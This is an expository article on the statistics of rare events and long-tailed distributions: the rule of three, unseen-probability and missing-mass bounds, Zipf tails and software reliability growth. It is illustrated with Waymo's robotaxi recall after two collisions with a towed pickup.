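# Statistics of rare events and the data needed to cover a long tail

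## Rare events, long tails and three different questions

The statistics of rare events is the part of probability theory that deals with things unlikely to happen in any one trial, such as a fatal crash in a given mile of driving or a severe drug reaction in a given patient. Rare events become a practical problem when a task has a long tail, meaning many kinds of situation that are each rare but whose combined probability is too large to ignore. If a thousand kinds of odd event each have a one in a million chance of happening per mile, a driver meets one about every thousand miles. Much of the literature concerns autonomous vehicles. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that engineers constantly discuss the "long-tail challenge" without a clear definition of it. They saw the same difficulty in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

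On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle, so that the pickup straddled a center turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither car had riders, and the damage was minor. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because it and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo began sending its fleet a fix on December 20 and finished by January 12. By the time of the recall notice in February, its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver. The Independent reported that this was Waymo's first recall. The company issued another in November 2026, over closed freeway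 lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, as Hogan wrote in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

A rare event like the one with the tow truck in Phoenix raises three questions. The first is how far a fleet must drive before it encounters such an event. The second is what the software then needs in order to handle the next one. The third is what evidence would convince a skeptic that it now can.

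### Trials, rates and independence

The simplest model divides experience into trials, such as miles, trips or patients, and the event happens in each trial with probability p. Trials are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probability of the event in any of the others.

Driving has no natural unit of trial, so statisticians often use a continuous version with an event rate λ, the expected number of events per mile. Joyce (2014), in *The Poisson process*, builds the model from three assumptions:

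- The numbers of events in two stretches that do not overlap are independent.
- The chance of an event in a very short stretch is proportional to its length, and λ is the constant of proportion.
- The chance of two events in the same very short stretch is negligible.

Let P(t) be the probability that a car travels a distance t with no event. To travel t + h without an event, the car must get through both stretches without one. Because the two stretches are independent, their probabilities multiply, so P(t+h) = P(t) × P(h). For small h, P(h) is about 1 − λh, so P decreases at a rate of λ times its current value. The only function that does this and starts at 1 is P(t) = e^(−λt). Similar reasoning gives the probability of exactly k events as (λt)^k e^(−λt) / k!, which is the Poisson distribution. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Poisson process* lists among its applications radioactive decay, phone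 calls and the deaths of Prussian soldiers from horse kicks.

Safety engineers use the model too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automatic emergency braking, where the event of interest is a car braking hard for no reason. It follows an example in ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when a driving function falls short even though no part has broken.

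The assumptions are strong, and the Phoenix case clearly violates independence. One badly hitched pickup produced two collisions, which count as two events but provide little more information than one. The rate is also not constant if the fleet moves to a snowier city or the company changes the software.

### The chance of meeting it at least once

The chance that one trial passes without the event is 1 − p. The chance that n independent trials all do so is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one encounter is therefore

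1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The approximation holds when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is then very close to −p. The approximate value depends only on np, the expected number of encounters.

A one-in-a-million event has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million trials. It occurs once on average, but some runs contain two or more occurrences, so others must contain none. For an event with probability p, the chance of at least one occurrence in n trials is about 1 − e^(−np), which equals 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, when n = 1/p. Raising that chance to 95% requires e^(−np) to fall to 0.05, which happens when np is 2.996, so it takes about 3/p trials.

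| Number of trials | Chance of at least one encounter |
|---|---|
| 0.1/p | 9.5% |
| 0.69/p | 50% |
| 1/p | 63% |
| 3/p | 95% |
| 4.6/p | 99% |
| 6.9/p | 99.9% |

Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi comes across a pickup towed like that one once every 10 million miles on average. A fleet that has driven 10 million miles then has a 63% chance of having seen at least one, and it needs 30 million miles to reach 95%. A person driving 15,000 miles a year would wait about 670 years on average. If there are a thousand different oddities, each equally rare, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles will have missed about 370 of them on average.

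### When nothing has gone wrong yet

So far we have taken p as known and asked how large n must be. Usually, though, a surgeon has done n operations or a fleet has driven n miles without the bad event, and we want to know how large p could still be. Setting the same expression for the probability of no events, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If p were any higher, a record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time.

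Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damaged blood vessels. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, against an exact 14%. Drug regulators also rely on the rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and notes that such a side effect can be listed as more frequent than it really is.

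That oddity arises because people read 3/n, an upper bound, as an estimate. A standard example concerns a new contrast agent, the dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one had caused none in 167. By the rule of three, its risk is at most 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. So 167 patients without a reaction are far too few to show that the new agent is as safe, which would take about 2,000. But the bound does not mean that the new agent is probably twelve times worse.

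"95% confidence" describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If a great many people computed bounds this way, and all the assumptions held, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. It does not mean that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being right, a reading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists among the common fallacies. A statement of that kind requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the data came in.

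With zero events, the result depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reanalyzed the contrast agent data and found that priors statisticians treat as neutral gave 95% points ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent's record gave a 95% point of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022%.

They also had a personal reason to distrust the bound. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a disorder that affects one child in 250,000. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. Their own best estimate of that rate raised her chance to 5.3%, so the "conservative" number had understated the danger almost threefold.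 In safety work the bound usually errs on the side of caution, but it can do the opposite when used in a further calculation where a higher value gives a more reassuring result.

If vehicles drive ten million miles without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that their failure rate is at most one per 3.3 million miles. The research organization RAND got its well-known mileage figures by applying this sort of calculation to much rarer events.

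### How often and how bad

Writers on this subject use "tail" for two different properties. Heavy-tailed frequencies fall slowly with rank, so rare kinds together keep a substantial share of the total probability. Words are the usual example, since a few are very common but there are so many rare ones that a reader keeps running into unfamiliar words. When severity, the harm or gain per event, is fat-tailed, a few extreme events dominate the total.

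A lottery shows severity without the frequency problem. The list of possible prizes is short and public. But Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points out that the results of a million Powerball tickets would probably include no prize of $1 million or more. The odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so by the formula above, the chance that the sample includes one is about 0.3%. An average payout calculated from those tickets would almost certainly leave out the prize that matters most. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for some 30 years, calls severe crashes a kind of inverse lottery win.

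In text, by contrast, misreading one rare word usually does no more harm than misreading another. Driving may well have both properties, and they need separate treatment because one lethal oddity can matter more than a long list of harmless ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) makes this point about the diagrams in ISO 21448, where the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Risk also depends on how likely each scenario is and how much harm results.

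For frequencies, the usual mathematical description is a ranked power law, or Zipf rule. Sort the kinds of situation from most to least common. The k-th kind then has probability proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number, the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. The differences are large, as a direct calculation over an endless list of kinds shows:

| Tail exponent a | Share of the most common kind | Share of all kinds beyond the 100th |
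|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 9.4% | 60% |

At a = 0.1, the kinds of event ranked beyond the millionth together make up about 24% of all events. An engineer who had dealt with the hundred most common kinds would be nearly finished if a = 1, but would still have most of the work left if a = 0.1.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, uses this rule and notes that many real datasets roughly follow it, including word frequencies. Where nobody has counted, the rule remains an assumption, and *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) takes it as a hypothesis about the features of real data. The rule also depends on someone being able to say what counts as one kind, which is harder for road scenes than for words. Koopman's example is a stop sign on a pole with a person's hand on it. Pedestrians,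 poles and stop signs are all common, but this combination is unusual. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

### Met, learned, demonstrated

In everyday talk about "experience", people confuse three questions: whether the system has met the rare case, whether it has learned to handle it, and whether anyone has demonstrated that the system is safe. Hutter's model describes one kind of learner for which the first two questions have the same answer. This learner stores every labeled case it has met, answers correctly whenever the same case returns, and fails on everything new.

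Real systems depart from this in both directions. The second Phoenix collision came minutes after the fleet had encountered the same pickup, before anyone had changed the software in response. Koopman warns that even deliberate retraining on a problem case sometimes does not fix it, citing a school district's unsuccessful effort to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. Liu and Feng give a mathematical reason why a system can be slow to learn from the rare cases it meets. Training adjusts a network by averaging a signal over many examples. If only one example in a million carries useful information about safety, then under their assumptions the noise in that average, measured as variance, is at least a million times what it would be if training used only the useful examples. A system may also cope with a case it has never met because the case is similar enough to others, as human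 drivers routinely do.

Demonstration is a separate question because it concerns what an outsider has grounds to believe. A car may handle every towed pickup perfectly from the day of the update, but the evidence for this may still be thin. Waymo reported that it had tested and validated its fix, but this covers one known scenario and does not bound the rate of failures from scenarios nobody has thought of. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that ISO 21448 makes a related distinction, sorting scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough.

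A successful demonstration does not imply that the system has met or learned any particular case. The rule of three bounds the total rate of failure over the conditions in which the miles were driven. A fleet could satisfy a strict bound without having met thousands of kinds of situation, as long as these were rare enough in total or the cars happened to cope with them. The bound also does not automatically apply to new software. Miles driven before an update are evidence about the old version, and counting them toward the new one requires an argument that the update did not make something else worse.

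## Theory: how fast experience covers a long tail

Theorists who calculate how quickly experience covers a long tail usually start with a learner like Hutter's, which handles only the kinds of situation it has already seen. Its chance of failing on the next situation equals the unseen probability, the chance that the situation is of a new kind.

### The formula for unseen probability

Suppose kind k comes up with probability p_k on each observation, the observations are independent, and the probabilities never change. All n observations miss kind k with probability (1 − p_k)^n. The next observation is of kind k with probability p_k. The product of the two is the chance that the next situation is of kind k and that the learner has never met that kind. Adding up over all kinds gives the expected unseen probability:

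U(n) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n ≈ Σ p_k e^(−n p_k)

In a world with three kinds, whose probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, the first kind contributes practically nothing to the sum after 10 observations, the second contributes 3.5% and the third 0.9%, so U(10) is 4.4%. After 100 observations U has fallen to 0.37%, nearly all of it from the third kind.

The easiest case is a world of K equally likely kinds. Each has probability 1/K, so the sum consists of K identical terms, and

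U(n) = K × (1/K) × (1 − 1/K)^n = (1 − 1/K)^n ≈ e^(−n/K).

The unseen probability declines exponentially. With 1,000 equally likely kinds, it is 37% after 1,000 observations, 10% after 2,300, 1% after 4,600 and 0.1% after 6,900. Each tenfold reduction takes another 2,300 observations, or 2.3K observations for K kinds.

If the list of kinds is finite but the probabilities differ, U(n) is a mixture of exponentials. Hutter describes how such a curve can decline in phases, quickly while the common kinds turn up and then more slowly. Eventually, the probability of the rarest kind determines the rate of decline.

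### Zipf frequencies

Now let the probabilities follow the Zipf rule, p_k = c k^−(1+a), where a is the tail exponent and c makes the probabilities add up to one. A rough argument already gives the right answer. A kind with p_k well above 1/n has probably turned up in n observations, and a kind with p_k well below 1/n probably has not. The rank at which p_k equals 1/n is

k* = (cn)^(1/(1+a)).

If we treat the learner as having met every kind up to rank k* and none beyond it, the unseen probability is the total probability of the kinds beyond k*. Replacing that sum with an integral gives about (c/a) × k*^(−a), and substituting for k* makes this proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)).

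The full calculation does without the pretense. It replaces the sum U(n) by an integral over the rank x and changes the variable to u = n c x^−(1+a), which is the expected number of times that the learner has met the kind at rank x. The result is

U(n) ≈ C n^(−a/(1+a)), where C = c^(1/(1+a)) × Γ(a/(1+a)) / (1+a).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The constant C has little effect, as it is 0.69 at a = 1, 0.94 at a = 0.5 and 1.12 at a = 0.1. The exponent is important because it turns exponential decline into a power law. Hutter fitted power laws to artificial Zipf data with a = 1 and a = 0.1, and they fit well except at very small n.

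Hutter wanted to explain why the errors of large neural networks fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 1/2. Textbook models with a fixed number of parameters typically give 1/2 or 1. In his model the exponent is below 1/2 whenever a is below 1. Others have since derived the same exponent in other ways. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) derives it for a network learning separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives it by treating learning as a frontier that advances through the ranked list, much like k* above.

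When there are infinitely many kinds, the unseen probability falls slowly even without a heavy tail. Hutter shows that it falls only as 1/n even if the probabilities of the kinds fall exponentially with rank, a much lighter tail than any Zipf rule. No distribution over infinitely many kinds can keep the unseen probability much below 1/n indefinitely.

### Which kinds remain, and how many turn up

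After n observations, a kind with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^n to the probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind. This contribution peaks at p = 1/(n+1). It is small for much more common kinds, which the learner has almost certainly met, and for much rarer kinds, which are very unlikely to come next. After a million observations, a one-in-a-million kind contributes about 800 times as much as a kind ten times more common, and about four times as much as one ten times rarer.

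A single kind contributes most to the error when its probability is near 1/n, which is why Hutter says that such kinds dominate it. This also explains why ten times the data clears away kinds that are about ten times rarer. But very rare kinds can contribute more in total because there are so many of them. By the integral above, kinds within a factor of ten of 1/n hold about two-thirds of the unseen probability when a = 1. When a = 0.1, they hold only 16%, and almost all the rest belongs to rarer kinds. If the tail is very heavy, the next new kind a fleet meets is therefore probably not one that it narrowly missed before.

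Kind k has turned up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_k)^n, so the expected number of kinds met is the sum of these probabilities over all k. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives this formula in a survey of results that go back to Bahadur and Karlin. Under the Zipf rule, the expected number grows in proportion to k*, as n^(1/(1+a)). Linguists call this kind of vocabulary growth Heaps' law.

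With fixed frequencies, the number of kinds met always grows more slowly than n. The learner can meet at most J of the J most common kinds, and the average number of other kinds it meets is at most n multiplied by their total probability. A large enough J makes that total as small as we like, so the number of kinds met per observation must shrink toward zero as n grows. Gnedin and colleagues also report that the actual number of kinds met, divided by its expected value, tends to one as n grows.

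The expected number of new kinds in the next observation equals the unseen probability. If a learner meets a new kind once every hundred observations, its unseen probability is about 1%.

### What a tenfold cut costs

Cutting n^(−a/(1+a)) to a tenth takes 10^(1+1/a) times as much data. The table applies the formulas above to a learner that has made a million observations.

| Tail exponent a | Kinds met so far | Unseen probability | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
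|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.07% | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.5 | 14,000 | 0.94% | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.1 | 350,000 | 32% | 2,000 times as much | 10^11 times as much |

Covering the tail in the last row is infeasible. The learner has already met 350,000 kinds of situation, yet almost a third of the situations it meets next will be of a new kind. Reducing that share from 32% to 3.2% would take 10^17 observations. A fleet that made a billion observations a day would need about 270,000 years.

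These figures assume that the Zipf rule continues forever, but it must stop somewhere if the list of kinds is finite. In Hutter's example, the first 20,469 words of a text file, more than half of the different words occur only once. The learning curve roughly follows a power law for a while and then drops faster because the learner is running out of new words. However, *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) notes that although the number of kinds met must eventually level off when the list is finite, real data often show no sign of this. A learner may therefore not see enough data to benefit from the list being finite.

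### Two worlds with the same share of rare situations

The time a learner needs to cover a long tail depends on more than the tail's total probability. Suppose that in each of two worlds, rare situations make up 1% of everything that happens, and the learner already knows the common ones. The first world has 100 kinds of rare situation, each with probability 10^−4. The second has a million kinds, each with probability 10^−8.

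After 50,000 observations, a learner in either world has seen about 500 rare situations. In the first world, the chance that a given rare kind has not yet appeared is e^(−5), so the unseen probability is 1% × 0.0067, or 0.0067%. In the second, that chance is e^(−0.0005), so the unseen probability is 0.9995%.

| | 100 kinds at 10^−4 | A million kinds at 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare situations met | 500 | 500 |
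| Different rare kinds met | 99.3 on average | 500 |
| Unseen probability | 0.0067% | 0.9995% |
| Average wait for the next new kind | 15,000 observations | 100 observations |

So the same experience removes over 99% of the unseen probability in the first world and only 0.05% in the second. The second learner would need 500 million observations to do as well as the first. A learner can tell which world it is in from how often rare kinds repeat, but not from the share of rare situations in the log. Each rare kind has come up about five times in the first world, while there are hardly any repeats in the second. Statisticians use such counts to estimate unseen probability.

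These figures are averages, and a particular learner may do better or worse. In the first world, about half of learners would have met all hundred kinds. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any frequencies on a finite list of kinds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual unseen probability exceeds its average by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/n). For 50,000 observations and 95% confidence, this allows an excess of 0.77 percentage points, which is far too loose to be useful in the first world. For a learner with 32% unseen after a million observations, it allows only 0.17 points at the same confidence. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) shows that under a heavy tail, the actual unseen probability also stays close to its average when the difference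 is measured relative to that average.

### A bound that needs no assumed frequencies

Often nobody knows the frequencies, and guessing a tail exponent is dangerous when the answer depends on it so strongly. If there are at most K kinds, though, we can bound the unseen probability whatever their frequencies are. No single kind can contribute more than the peak value of p(1 − p)^n, which is less than 1/(en), where e is 2.718. Adding up K such contributions gives

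U(n) ≤ K/(en).

Berend and Kontorovich prove this in *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) and give a tighter bound, e^(−n/K), for n up to K. With 1,000 kinds, a learner needs at most 3.7 million observations to bring the expected total probability of the kinds it hasn't seen down to 0.01%. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many observations.

The bound can be far too high. For the 100 rare kinds in the first world above, it gives 0.074%, eleven times the true figure. But no one can improve it much without knowing more about the frequencies. Berend and Kontorovich construct a world where the true figure comes close to the bound, with one very common kind and K − 1 kinds that each have a probability of 1/(n+1). That world is designed for one particular n. With much more data, the learner would soon see all its kinds, and a different world would be the worst case.

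If the number of kinds is infinite, there is no general guarantee of how fast the unseen probability falls. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence of numbers that falls to zero, however slowly, some set of frequencies keeps the expected unseen probability above that sequence at every n. A guarantee therefore requires a justified assumption about K or something else about the tail, which is hard to provide when the kinds are as ill-defined as those of road scenes.

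Software engineers had found much the same bound earlier. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, considered a program with N faults, where fault i causes failures at rate λ_i. They made three assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others.
- The failure rates stay constant, because people keep using the program in the same way.
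- Engineers find and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

A fault then survives a period of use t with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). The program's expected failure rate after use t is therefore at most N/(et). Faults here correspond to kinds, and time in use corresponds to the number of observations.

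Bishop and Bloomfield found the result surprising because it lets an engineer predict long-term reliability on the day of release, given only an estimate of the number of faults. They tested it on three programs from an earlier experiment, which together contained 31 faults. After 100,000 test cycles, the bound implies an average of at least 8,800 cycles between failures. Most of the observed times to failure were better than the bound. One was far worse, and it came from a fault that a correction had introduced. The test was easier than a real prediction, since they knew the number of faults in hindsight. In field data, telephone switches sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, but their reliability dropped after long use, apparently because new installations used the software differently.

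They also described an extreme case, similar to the second of the two worlds above, in which a program contains infinitely many infinitely small faults. Testing and correcting such a program does not improve its failure rate. For realistic programs, they expected the bound to be pessimistic by less than a factor of ten. Bishop and Bloomfield later obtained a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve.

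### The learner and the environment

Psychologists and engineers plotted learning curves long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1899, Bryan and Harter measured how telegraph operators learned the code. In 1936, Wright noticed that each doubling of an aircraft factory's total output cut the labor per plane by the same fraction. Researchers have argued for decades about whether such curves are exponential or follow a power law, and what their shape implies about the learner's mind.

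*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) uses a general model of experience from Belov and Novikov (2021), which was meant to cover individuals, groups and whole societies. In this model, the level of learning is the probability that the next situation is one that the learner has already mastered and not forgotten. If one encounter is enough for mastery and nothing is forgotten, the shortfall from 1 is exactly the unseen probability, the chance that the next situation is new. Novikov proves that equally likely situations produce an exponential curve and Zipf frequencies produce a power law with exponent a/(1+a). He credits earlier work with Grebenkov for deriving the same exponent from debugging, assembly and repair work, and notes that it agrees with Hutter's.

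He concludes that the shape of the curve depends mainly on how often the environment produces each situation, and only secondarily on the learner. A mechanic and a neural network can have the same curve because both are working through a long list of rare problems. The dependence on the environment is a theorem within the model, where the same learner has an exponential curve in one environment and a power-law curve in another.

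The long-tail explanation is harder to establish for real learning curves, because Novikov shows that two other mechanisms also produce power laws. One is a population of learners who each improve exponentially but at different rates, and the other is neural network training in which some components of the error shrink much more slowly than others. He considers it practically impossible to tell the three apart from data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* mentions another source, data with a hierarchical structure, which many people think language and images have. Novikov concludes that nobody can infer a learner's inner workings from its curve. By the same reasoning, a power-law curve isn't enough to infer a long tail. A fleet whose failures decline as a power law may be facing a heavy tail of situations, or its engineers may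 be fixing the easy problems first.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission in these models is generalization. Novikov's model treats each situation as either mastered or not, so learning to handle one doesn't help with another. He lists this as a limitation, and Hutter calls his own model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. In most applications no input repeats exactly, so a learner that needed exact repeats would never get anything right. Hutter suggests dividing the inputs into cells of similar cases and treating each cell as one kind. The formulas then nearly apply if the cells are fixed in advance. More plausibly, a learner's idea of which cases are similar changes as it sees more data, which would alter the curve. Whether neural networks need to have seen a rare case to handle it is a question for experiments.

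The model also assumes that one encounter with a kind is enough to master it. Zou and colleagues show that if a learner needs m encounters with each kind, the exponent does not change and the unmastered probability is larger only by a constant factor. When a = 1, a learner that needs ten encounters has about 3.5 times as much unmastered probability as one that needs a single encounter, and when a = 0.1 it has only about 1.3 times as much. In the software version, Bishop and Bloomfield find that if engineers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the bound rises to Nd/(et).

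A third assumption is that the frequencies never change. When they do, the unseen probability can go up as well as down. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several modes of use that customers adopt one after another. The failure rate can jump each time a new mode begins, because that part of the program has not been used before. The bound holds again once customers have used every mode. A robotaxi fleet that expands to a new city is in a similar position.

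Frequencies can also change because someone chooses them. Novikov asks what mix of training examples is best when the frequencies of later situations are known. In his example there are four kinds of situation, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With 5 training examples, the best plan leaves out the rarest kind. This goes against the common advice to include at least a few examples of everything, but it applies only to small training sets and to a learner that cannot generalize. With 20 examples, the best plan is close to equal shares, which cover 99.7% of later situations on average, compared with 97.6% for a mix that copies the real frequencies.

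Observations are rarely independent. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give the example of words in a sentence, which depend heavily on the words before them. A car will encounter fewer kinds of situation in a thousand miles on one road in one afternoon than in a thousand miles spread over a year, so n in these formulas should count independent observations, not miles.

### Forgetting

In all the formulas so far, a learner with unlimited data eventually covers everything. Forgetting can change that, to an extent that depends on when it happens.

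In one version of Novikov's model, each time a kind of situation comes up, a learner who has not mastered it masters it with probability w, and a learner who has mastered it forgets it with probability u. Learning and forgetting eventually balance, so the level of learning approaches w/(w+u) instead of 100%. If w is 0.9 and u is 0.1, the limit is 90%. Rare kinds take longer to reach their limit, but it is the same as for common ones, because in this version the learner forgets a kind only when it comes up.

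A neural network in training is more likely to lose what it has learned while it is busy with other things. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, model this with a memory of each kind that grows at a learning rate η whenever the kind appears and shrinks by a fraction d at every step, whether it appears or not. On average the strength of the memory settles at

(1−d)ηp / (d + (1−d)ηp)

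of its full value, where p is the probability of the kind. The memory reaches half strength when p is about d/η. Much more common kinds survive almost intact, and much rarer ones fade nearly to nothing between appearances. More training does not help, since the forgetting continues as well. Under a Zipf rule, the number of kinds that the learner retains at first grows as n^(1/(1+a)), just like the number of kinds met, and then stops growing.

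How much this matters again depends on the tail. Suppose η is 0.1 and d is one in a million, which puts the threshold at a probability of one in 100,000. If a = 1, kinds below the threshold make up about 0.25% of all situations. If a = 0.1, they make up about 41%, and the learner will keep handling most of those situations badly however long it trains.

Gao and colleagues also found that when memories received the same number of exposures at different times, the outcome depended on the timing, so a count of past encounters is not enough to tell what a learner still knows. They found too that when different kinds share parameters, as they do in a neural network, the features that survive are those that enough kinds have in common. A rare kind may therefore be safe from forgetting if the features needed to handle it also occur in common kinds.

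## Measured frequencies and estimates of what is unseen

The formulas for coverage assume that frequencies are known, but for most tasks nobody has measured them. Measuring them takes a long record, an agreed list of the kinds of event to count, and a figure for how much use the record covers. Data on the amount of use is often missing. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Derek Jones (2020) complains that in most data on software faults, the faults "just magically appear", with no sign of how many people were using the program or for how long.

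### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

One exception is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of design errors that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. IBM charged by machine usage, so it had a record of use. Jones calls the data set tiny, but it remains one of the few public ones of its kind.

Adams estimated the average time a machine would run before a given fault caused trouble. A chart in lecture slides by Hatton (2000) groups these times in steps from 1.6 to 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Customers could run into such faults only because so many machines were in use. If 5,000 machines run all year, each of these faults will cause about one failure among them.

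A third of the faults can cause much less than a third of the failures, because a fault that appears every 1.6 years causes about 3,000 times as many failures as one that appears every 5,000 years. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) concluded from Adams's figures that testing can find, at most, the faults behind two-thirds of a program's failures. If the third is a share of faults, as Littlewood and Strigini say, that conclusion is far too pessimistic. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive maintenance came from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults early.

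In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball found that in Adams's distribution, the density ρ(ε) of faults with failure rate ε was proportional to ε^−1.5 among the more frequent faults and to ε^−1 among the rarer ones. Under a Zipf rule with tail exponent a, ρ is proportional to ε^−(1+1/(1+a)), so −1.5 corresponds to a = 1. An exponent of −1 is the limit as a grows without bound, so it implies a lighter tail than any Zipf rule.

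With a = 1, the failure rate falls as 1/√t, where t is the time in use, so 100 times as much use cuts it tenfold. Where ρ is proportional to ε^−1, the rate falls as 1/t, and 100 times as much use cuts it a hundredfold. An engineer forecasting from only the frequent faults would have been too pessimistic about the rare ones. This result depends on how the tables are read, since Brady and colleagues think that Adams misinterpreted them and had tabulated ε × ρ(ε) instead of ρ(ε).

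Littlewood and Strigini give a second set of measurements, from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of execution time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing made the program only 3.7 times as reliable. These figures fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.53, close to what a = 1 predicts. However, they come from only one program, and Novikov showed that a power-law curve can arise without a long tail.

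### How far drivers deviate

For driving, the best recent measurements concern a different quantity. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, collected recordings of human drivers and automated vehicles in the United States, Europe and China. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration from its recent motion, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. They then counted how often the actual acceleration was more than x of those standard deviations from the predicted value. In every dataset they fitted the same formula,

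P(deviation greater than x) = (1 + x/s)^(−b),

where s sets the scale and b sets how fast the tail falls. The 1 in the bracket is the "shift", and makes the probability equal 1 when x is zero.

The shifted power law fits well, with an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. Traffic simulators usually assume a Gaussian, or bell curve, instead. Deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average 71,000 times as common as the Gaussian predicted, but 0.88 times as common as the shifted power law predicted. When Chen and colleagues used their formula in a simulator, its crash rates were consistent with real ones.

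This supports only limited conclusions, because the formula is flexible enough to fit both heavy and light tails. The fitted values of b range from 1.2 for Argoverse 2, a dataset of automated driving, to 4.3 for Waymo's data and 67 for one set of human drivers at an intersection. Far out in the tail, a deviation twice as large is 2.4 times rarer in Argoverse 2 and 20 times rarer in Waymo's data. For the human drivers, s is so large that the curve is practically exponential over any range that matters.

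The test may also have been unfair to the Gaussian. For one dataset, MicroSimACC, the fitted curve puts 21% of readings more than five standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality limits this share to 4% for any distribution if the standard deviation is correct. The network must therefore have predicted too small a spread, which would make any Gaussian fit poorly.

Finally, these data measure the size of deviations, not the kind of situation that caused them. Hard braking for a child and for a plastic bag may give the same reading. The data support the view that extreme maneuvers are much more common than a bell curve implies, but a fleet operator can't use them to estimate how many kinds of unusual situation exist.

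### Power law or lognormal?

Words and species are the best-measured cases, because people mostly agree on what counts as one word or one species. Hutter counted the words in a text file, and geneticists count genetic variants to work out how many more genomes they must sequence to find most of the variants. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, consider power-law tails a natural assumption for many applications because they occur in many kinds of data.

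A lognormal distribution can look very similar to a power law. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola, but a short stretch of a wide parabola is nearly straight. Seeing the curvature requires data across many powers of ten, including the rare end, where there are the fewest observations. A lognormal's slope on such a graph is exactly −1 at the median rate and steeper above it, so the lognormal in Bishop and Bloomfield's later model would produce a change from −1.5 to −1 like the one in Adams's data.

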